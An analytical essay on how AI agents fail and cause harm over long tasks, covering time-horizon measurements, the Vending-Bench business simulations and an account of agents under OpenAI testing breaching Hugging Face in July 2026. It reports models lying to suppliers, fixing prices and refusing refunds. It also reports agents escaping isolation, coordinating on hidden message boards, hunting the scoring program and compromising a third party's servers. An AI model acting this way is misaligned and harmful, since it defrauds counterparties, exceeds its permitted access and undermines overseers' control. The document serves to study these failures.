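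Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original data for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

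A tenfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Success on checkable tasks also may not carry over to work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

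None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

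A system can plan far ahead and still be able to do very little. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which gave a profit 14 rounds away about half the weight of an immediate one. But they could only set prices, so they would fail every task in METR's collection.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's curves could be explained simply if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50 per cent time horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks,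 any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, which can be written as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $T$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

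The two hypotheses have very different implications for an agent with a 27-hour time horizon:

| | Constant rate ($k=1$) | Falling rate ($k=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes 99% of the time | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Longest task it completes 80% of the time | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Chance of completing a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |

The top row matters most for work where mistakes have serious consequences, but it is also the least certain. Ord notes that the curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and implies a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

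A deeper problem with inferring a falling failure rate from such curves is that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent chance of failure per minute and the other half a 10 per cent chance. On average, an agent succeeds at 63 per cent of ten-minute tasks, 47 per cent of twenty-minute tasks and 39 per cent of thirty-minute tasks. Success therefore drops by 37 per cent over the first ten minutes, by 25 per cent over the next ten and by 17 per cent over the ten after that. The failure rate appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

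Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and in METR's data, tasks of similar length do differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of succeeding at each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only one task in 64.

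Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve like Hamilton's, with $k$ below 1, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show, however, whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so one success at the longer task is more likely than two at the shorter one. If the rate rises, the opposite is true. The comparison allows for differences in difficulty as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

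Zhao applied this method to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older dataset, the evidence suggested a rising rate for the five most capable models. The evidence in the newer dataset was less clear. Zhao compared runs launched at different times and found signs of a rising rate in three of five leading models, but no such signs in any of ten models when keeping only tasks with measured human times.

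A rising rate could mean that mistakes lead to further mistakes, or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao points out that METR's data can't separate these explanations because it never includes the same task at several lengths. So it is unknown whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work, and forecasts of highly reliable agents that assume one answer deserve little confidence.

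### Where the mistakes enter

Records of individual runs show failures more directly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

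Wang and colleagues then had an AI model, Claude, read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The mistake that led to the failure typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

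In 34 runs, agents retried, replanned or responded in some other way, but they never fully removed the error. When they replanned, they typically changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so they soon got stuck again.

The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fix a mistake and finish the task. The mistakes also appear early in the runs partly because an agent that repeats itself without making progress makes its run longer. The annotations lack a systematic human check, although in 59 per cent of the runs that already had human labels, they placed the mistake within one step of those labels.

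The study gives good reason to doubt that mistakes are independent. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents reused the error in later steps. It also shows that a failure may matter little to anyone else. In 92 runs the agents did nothing to any shared or outside system, so the damage was a wrong answer or wasted time.

### Accidents or a wrong goal?

An agent that fails in the same way every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time probably isn't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study what happens to errors as models work for longer. They divided error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

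$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose one shop till overcharges every customer by €1, while another overcharges or undercharges each customer by €1 at random. Both tills have an average squared error of 1, but the first till's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. After 1,000 customers, the first till has taken €1,000 too much, while the second is typically within about €30 of the correct total. Bias is therefore the more likely source of cumulative harm.

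Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. They mainly measured "error incoherence", the share of error that comes from variance.

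This share rose in every type of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts had the higher share, even though they were about as accurate, so the rise does not seem to be fully explained by harder questions taking longer.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

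Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance. This doesn't help much when an agent sends payments or deletes files, because it can't average several attempts at those actions.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

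The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one and that the presentation of the research blurs the two. This seems right. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.20, half of it variance, and a new model has a total error of 0.01, 90% of it variance. The new model has the higher error incoherence (0.9 against 0.5), although its bias and variance are both much smaller and it would probably carry out a long plan better. Inconsistency between runs also differs from inconsistency within a run, because an agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each run and still pursue it steadily to the end.

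The tasks bear only indirectly on goal pursuit. A model answering a multiple-choice question has no resources to acquire, and answering a question about disconnection is different from resisting disconnection. Repairing software requires a series of actions, but the objective was to fix the software, as people wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between the objective and people's intentions. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, could come to account for most of the error as models improve.

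That mismatch is central to the claim about slow harm. A program that perfectly maximises profit, as a firm told it to, has no bias or variance relative to its objective, but customers may still overpay. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore provides modest evidence that long tasks don't by themselves lead models to pursue a consistent goal of their own, but almost none about harm from goals people give them.

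### Harm that grows while nothing fails

Suppose an agent manages a subscription that costs €100 a month and raises the charge by 0.5 per cent every month. After 60 months the charge is

$$€100 \times 1.005^{60} \approx €134.89,$$

an increase of about 35 per cent. Each customer has paid €1,012 more in total than at the original price. Even the largest monthly increase is only 67 cents, and the agent hasn't made a single error.

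Now suppose the agent has a fixed chance each month of breaking down so badly that the firm removes it and restores the old price.

| Chance of breakdown each month | Chance of still running after 60 months | Average overpayment per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | €46 |
| 1% | 55% | €678 |
| 0% | 100% | €1,012 |

The most reliable agent does about 22 times as much harm as the least reliable one. Errors and harm both compound here, each through repeated multiplication by a fixed number. Compounding errors reduce the chance that the agent is still working, while compounding harm means that each further month of its work does the customer more harm.

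The example assumes that a breakdown does no harm of its own, which isn't always true. Low or high error can occur with low or high harm:

| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | An agent writes a correct mathematical proof | An agent raises a charge every month, as its objective rewards |
| High error | An agent in a closed test waits for a reply that never comes | An agent repeats a payment without checking whether the first one went through |

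Someone who equates reliability with safety will judge the proof and the repeated payment correctly, but will wrongly approve the agent that keeps raising the charge and wrongly worry about the one that is stuck waiting. An agent that forgets a safety instruction during a long task is both unreliable and dangerous. Agents running simulated businesses have both broken down and colluded.

As METR's time horizons grow, agents should abandon or ruin fewer tasks of a given length, which reduces one source of accidents. But an agent with a harmful objective will also break down less often while pursuing it.

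Success rates can also hide harm within a single run. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a password. They then added four hazards:

- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
- an instruction hidden in a record
- a request to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve
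- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

With all four present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent, a slightly larger drop in percentage points but a smaller one in proportion. High reliability in a tidy test therefore only partly carried over to less tidy conditions.

Lia and Dipta also checked separately for violations, such as writing to an app outside the task, and found that a run could complete its task and still include one. A firm that counted only completed tasks would record such a run as a success. It would also miss the effects of the subscription agent, which would appear in five years of customers' bills but not in a log of failed tasks.

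## AI agents running simulated businesses

Vending-Bench is a family of tests in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for months of simulated time and tries to make money. Models from early 2025 mostly damaged their own businesses by misreading their situation or giving up. Several of the more capable models from 2026 made good profits over a full simulated year, but some also lied to suppliers, refused refunds or fixed prices with rivals.

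### The first version: businesses that broke down

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The model had to find wholesalers online, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from price, product variety, season and weather. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson are both founders of Andon Labs, the company that runs the tests.

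The individual jobs were easy, but the models couldn't keep doing them reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model tried to stock the machine with goods that hadn't arrived yet. It also misread the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly extreme legal threats.

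Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up. The failures look more like compounding errors, in which the model forms a false belief early and bases later steps on it. In a real market, the owner would have lost a few hundred dollars and some suppliers would have received strange emails.

### Version 2 and the Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, launched in November 2025, keeps the $500 starting balance but runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The model is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another but are scored separately.

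The models in these tests are told to make money, so a large balance is not evidence of instrumental convergence. A model gaining control over suppliers or rivals without being told to would be more relevant evidence.

Running a business for a year also doesn't require planning a year ahead. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, with fixed rules deciding how suppliers bargained. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on. GPT-5.6 Sol still turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.4 million. A model can apparently make a lot of money over a year without getting better at bargaining with suppliers, which is one of the main parts of the job.

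### What more capable models did in 2026

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017 in version 2 of the Vending-Bench simulation, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, between them formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

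Opus 4.8 behaved better when Andon Labs tested it in May. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, and the model fixed prices less often. It still raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after one price-fixing agreement, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937.

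Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Fable 5, returned to some of the older conduct. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

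In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least that wide would turn up in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the gap.

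Opus 5 followed in July. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, relays a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

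Five days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios and Andon Labs used a year-long contest for money. If they are, Anthropic's audit was a poor guide to how the model would behave as a competitor.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a change in the type of misconduct. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it made up prices when bargaining. In one run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price, which would save $350 on a thousand sodas.

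Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This rule excludes ordinary memory errors but probably also misses some real lies.

| Model | Average balance when running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Well below $10,937 | Price-fixing, but no lies found |
| Fable 5 (June) | Well below $10,937 | Price-fixing, a false quote, a plan to make a rival dependent |
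| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | Cartels in all six Arena games, broken agreements, discounts tied to rivals' prices |
| GPT-6 Astra (by September) | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, keeping goods it hadn't paid for, selling stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and rivals, hiding duplicate shipments, refusing most refunds |
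| Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | Lies to suppliers, refusing refunds, but no collusion |

### Did the misconduct pay?

Andon Labs traces Opus 4.8's low earnings mostly to poor management rather than to honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, including against malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

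Bargaining is harder to separate from honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and used false quotes to do so in at least some cases. Some of the difference in earnings may therefore come from Opus 4.8's better conduct, but nobody has measured how much.

Models can score well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than every model in the table that did, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. There is also plenty of room to improve honestly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times the best result in mid-November 2026, $16,484 by Gemini 4 Carbon.

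Price-fixing cannot explain the solo scores, because a model running alone has no rival models to collude with. Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average when running alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times both present the figure as the result of a competition.

The tests may also make lying look more profitable than it is. Fan and colleagues point out that suppliers played by a language model respond unpredictably and can be manipulated. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice before matching a quote.

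### Instruction, horizon, rivals or simulation?

These model comparisons hold most of the set-up constant, so they can't show what each part of it contributes. An experiment could separate the possible causes by giving one model the same business several times and changing one thing each time: the wording of the goal, the length of the year, the presence of rivals, or the signs that the business is simulated. Andon Labs' posts on these models report no such experiment. The existing results do rule out some simple explanations.

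GPT-6 Astra was also told to maximise its balance in the same test and didn't lie, so the instruction alone isn't enough to make a model lie. Differences between the models, probably from their training, must also matter. The instruction may still be necessary, since a model told to run an honest shop and make a modest profit would have less reason to invent quotes.

Price-fixing requires rivals, but Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both lied to suppliers when running alone. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena. That is plausible because the Arena adds new opportunities for misconduct, but the article is weak evidence that competition makes a model more willing to lie.

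The long horizon does not fully explain the false quotes and refused refunds, because a model that planned only a week ahead could gain from both. A false quote pays off within days, and a refused refund saves money at once. Planning further ahead might even improve conduct if customers remember how a seller treated them. Suppose a $3 refund keeps a customer who brings in 50 cents of profit a week. The refund pays for itself in six weeks, so a far-sighted seller would pay it until about six weeks before the end of the year. But the sales formula in the first version of the test had no term for reputation. If version 2 works in the same way, treating customers honestly brings no later reward, however far ahead a model plans.

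The attempt to make a rival dependent fits the long-horizon explanation better, because selling cheaply to a competitor gives up some profit now in return for control over its prices later. But the benefit could arrive within weeks, and none of the published cases shows that agents make such plans more often in longer simulations.

Models often recognise that they are in a simulation, which seems to make them behave worse in some cases and better in others. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered a price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to punish it for colluding. Andon Labs notes that earlier models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often gave ethical reasons for behaving well.

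*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of the test. The model placed only small orders, paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. The article also reports Andon Labs' view that this caution only partly explains the low score.

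A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour. More broadly, a simulation can't show how a model would act if it believed the money and customers were real. People who cheat in a video game usually behave differently in a real shop, but Petersson argues that nobody has shown this to be true of AI models.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic wanted to see how the simulated results would carry over to the physical world, and put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge under the name Claudius. Claudius once promised to deliver orders to customers itself, dressed in a blazer and tie, although it had no body. TechRadar reported that it also promised refunds it never processed. Opus 4.6 did something similar in simulation, but an unpaid refund alone doesn't show whether a model deceived the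 customer or lost track of its promise.

People dealing with these shops often took advantage of the agent. Latent Space's *Reality*, notes on a podcast with Andon Labs' founders, describes how people manipulated an election for the shop's "CEO" during Project Vend. Futurism reports that the agent at a newsroom shop with $1,000 to spend bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven real machines in company offices. The agents running them tended to put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit.

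Besides serving real customers, the real shops used older models, gave them different instructions and faced little competition. Comparing them with the 2026 Arena therefore can't show which of these differences led to better conduct.

Newer agents haven't yet done well in real markets either. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* showed agents running real online businesses that they had invented. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The profitable misconduct of 2026 therefore comes from simulations, and these agents would need to become much better at ordinary business before similar misconduct could do much damage in a real market.

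### Which of these harms would compound?

Most of the observed misconduct consists of repeated individual wrongs. If an agent refuses a hundred $3 refunds, customers lose $300, and the first refusal doesn't make the hundredth more costly. Grok 4.7's written policy of hiding duplicate shipments is similar. The written policy makes the conduct persistent, because the model can follow it without reconsidering, but the suppliers' total loss is still the sum of their losses on each shipment.

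Price-fixing also does cumulative harm. A 34 per cent increase raises the price of a $2 drink to $2.68, so someone who buys one on 250 working days a year pays an extra $170. The harm becomes systemic if every nearby seller joins the price-fixing. Opus 5's broken promises may have limited this harm, because customers pay less when a seller secretly undercuts its cartel partners.

False quotes could compound for a while. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had been paying prices about 79 per cent as high as the real ones. If that supplier agreed to match them and the agent repeated the trick twice more, each time starting from the latest discounted price, a $1 item would cost 79 cents, then 62, then 49. Suppliers' costs would soon stop the fall, and suppliers might then stop believing honest buyers as well.

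Making rivals dependent on one seller for supplies is the clearest candidate for lasting, compounding harm. A seller that supplies its competitors can order in larger quantities and get lower prices from wholesalers. It can use the savings to draw in more competitors, whose orders increase its advantage. Those already dependent on it then have less money to look for another supplier. Fable 5 planned the first step and Opus 5 offered the discounts, but neither case shows the full cycle. Andon Labs could test for it by running the Arena for several simulated years and measuring whether a seller's share of its rivals' supplies grows faster as that share gets larger.

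## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In most of the business tests, the suppliers and rivals that the agents cheated were simulated. In July 2026, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien describe it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems by themselves from start to finish.

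Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which the company summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They reconstructed events from the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

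### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see its models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

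Many agents had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way, and they kept trying. They bypassed the technical limits meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
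|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
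| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out a shared service. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it, which also erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent shares working login details for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
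| 12 July | Many agents stop running at about the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
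| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

### Why the agents kept going

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A previously unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

The impossibility of the task may not fully explain why agents joined the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they reasoned, and hard tasks take more reasoning. The published figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of longer reasoning, and they don't show how far ahead the agents planned.

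Within hours of setting up the main message board, many agents had worked out what the flag should be for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The intrusion therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

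The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think that most agents cared more about how the scoring worked. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for new arrivals:

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
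|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model sorted these reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its work carefully, so the order of the first two is uncertain. Either motive would make this a case of reward hacking. It was unusually serious because the agents worked for days and did damage outside the test.

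Some agents stopped working on their own tasks. One wrote: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the group learn something about the scoring. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent that expects to fail has little reason to protect its run, so giving it up is compatible with the usual theory of self-preservation. Helping the other agents is harder to explain, because the agent's own task gave it no reason to do so. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents were generalising from training in which they had official tools for collaborating. That seems more likely than that each agent calculated what it would get back, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared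 discoveries freely even when sharing brought them no clear benefit.

### How the effects built up

An agent normally loses its work when its run ends, but findings posted on the message board could remain available afterward. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which delegated parts of it. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

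The attack grew in the same way. One agent shared the login details on 10 July, and the next morning it found a way to get private information out of Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent confirmed the method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in all, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The failures did little to slow the group because agents could try many approaches at once and build on whatever worked.

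The agents' access compounded, since each set of stolen credentials helped them obtain more. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Their messaging showed less sign of compounding. In the main board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Over the next three hours, the total number of agents that had posted rose to 76, but they added only 765 messages. Traffic peaked on 11 July, partly because OpenAI had launched more agents by then.

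Rebuilding the shared service erased the first message board, but the agents had a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of that model's training runs. Training may therefore have preserved the habit of unauthorised communication after the messages were erased. The agents in the July attack also left material behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

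### Warnings that came early and stopped short

OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem before the intrusion. One of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before agents ran commands at Hugging Face, responders identified the message board and the test behind it, but let the run continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted testing two days later. The leaders of that response didn't know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant.

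The failure was therefore partly organisational. Different people held different pieces of the evidence, and those who could have stopped the tests didn't have all of it. Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. Even then, staff were responding to activity in OpenAI's own systems and learned only the next day that it was connected to Hugging Face.

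OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

Hugging Face lost control of private information within hours of the first successful attack and discovered the intrusion that same week, so the harm was not delayed, even though detection was late. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue an objective persistently and gather resources along the way, but much weaker evidence that the resulting harm takes months or years to appear.

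### Who bore the harm

Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered most of the known outside harm. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. At the time, the company was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer or partner data.

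The agents also used accounts whose login details were already exposed online. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's platform remained secure. OpenAI had to rebuild damaged systems and delay research, but it had chosen to run the test. Its customers' data and products were unaffected.

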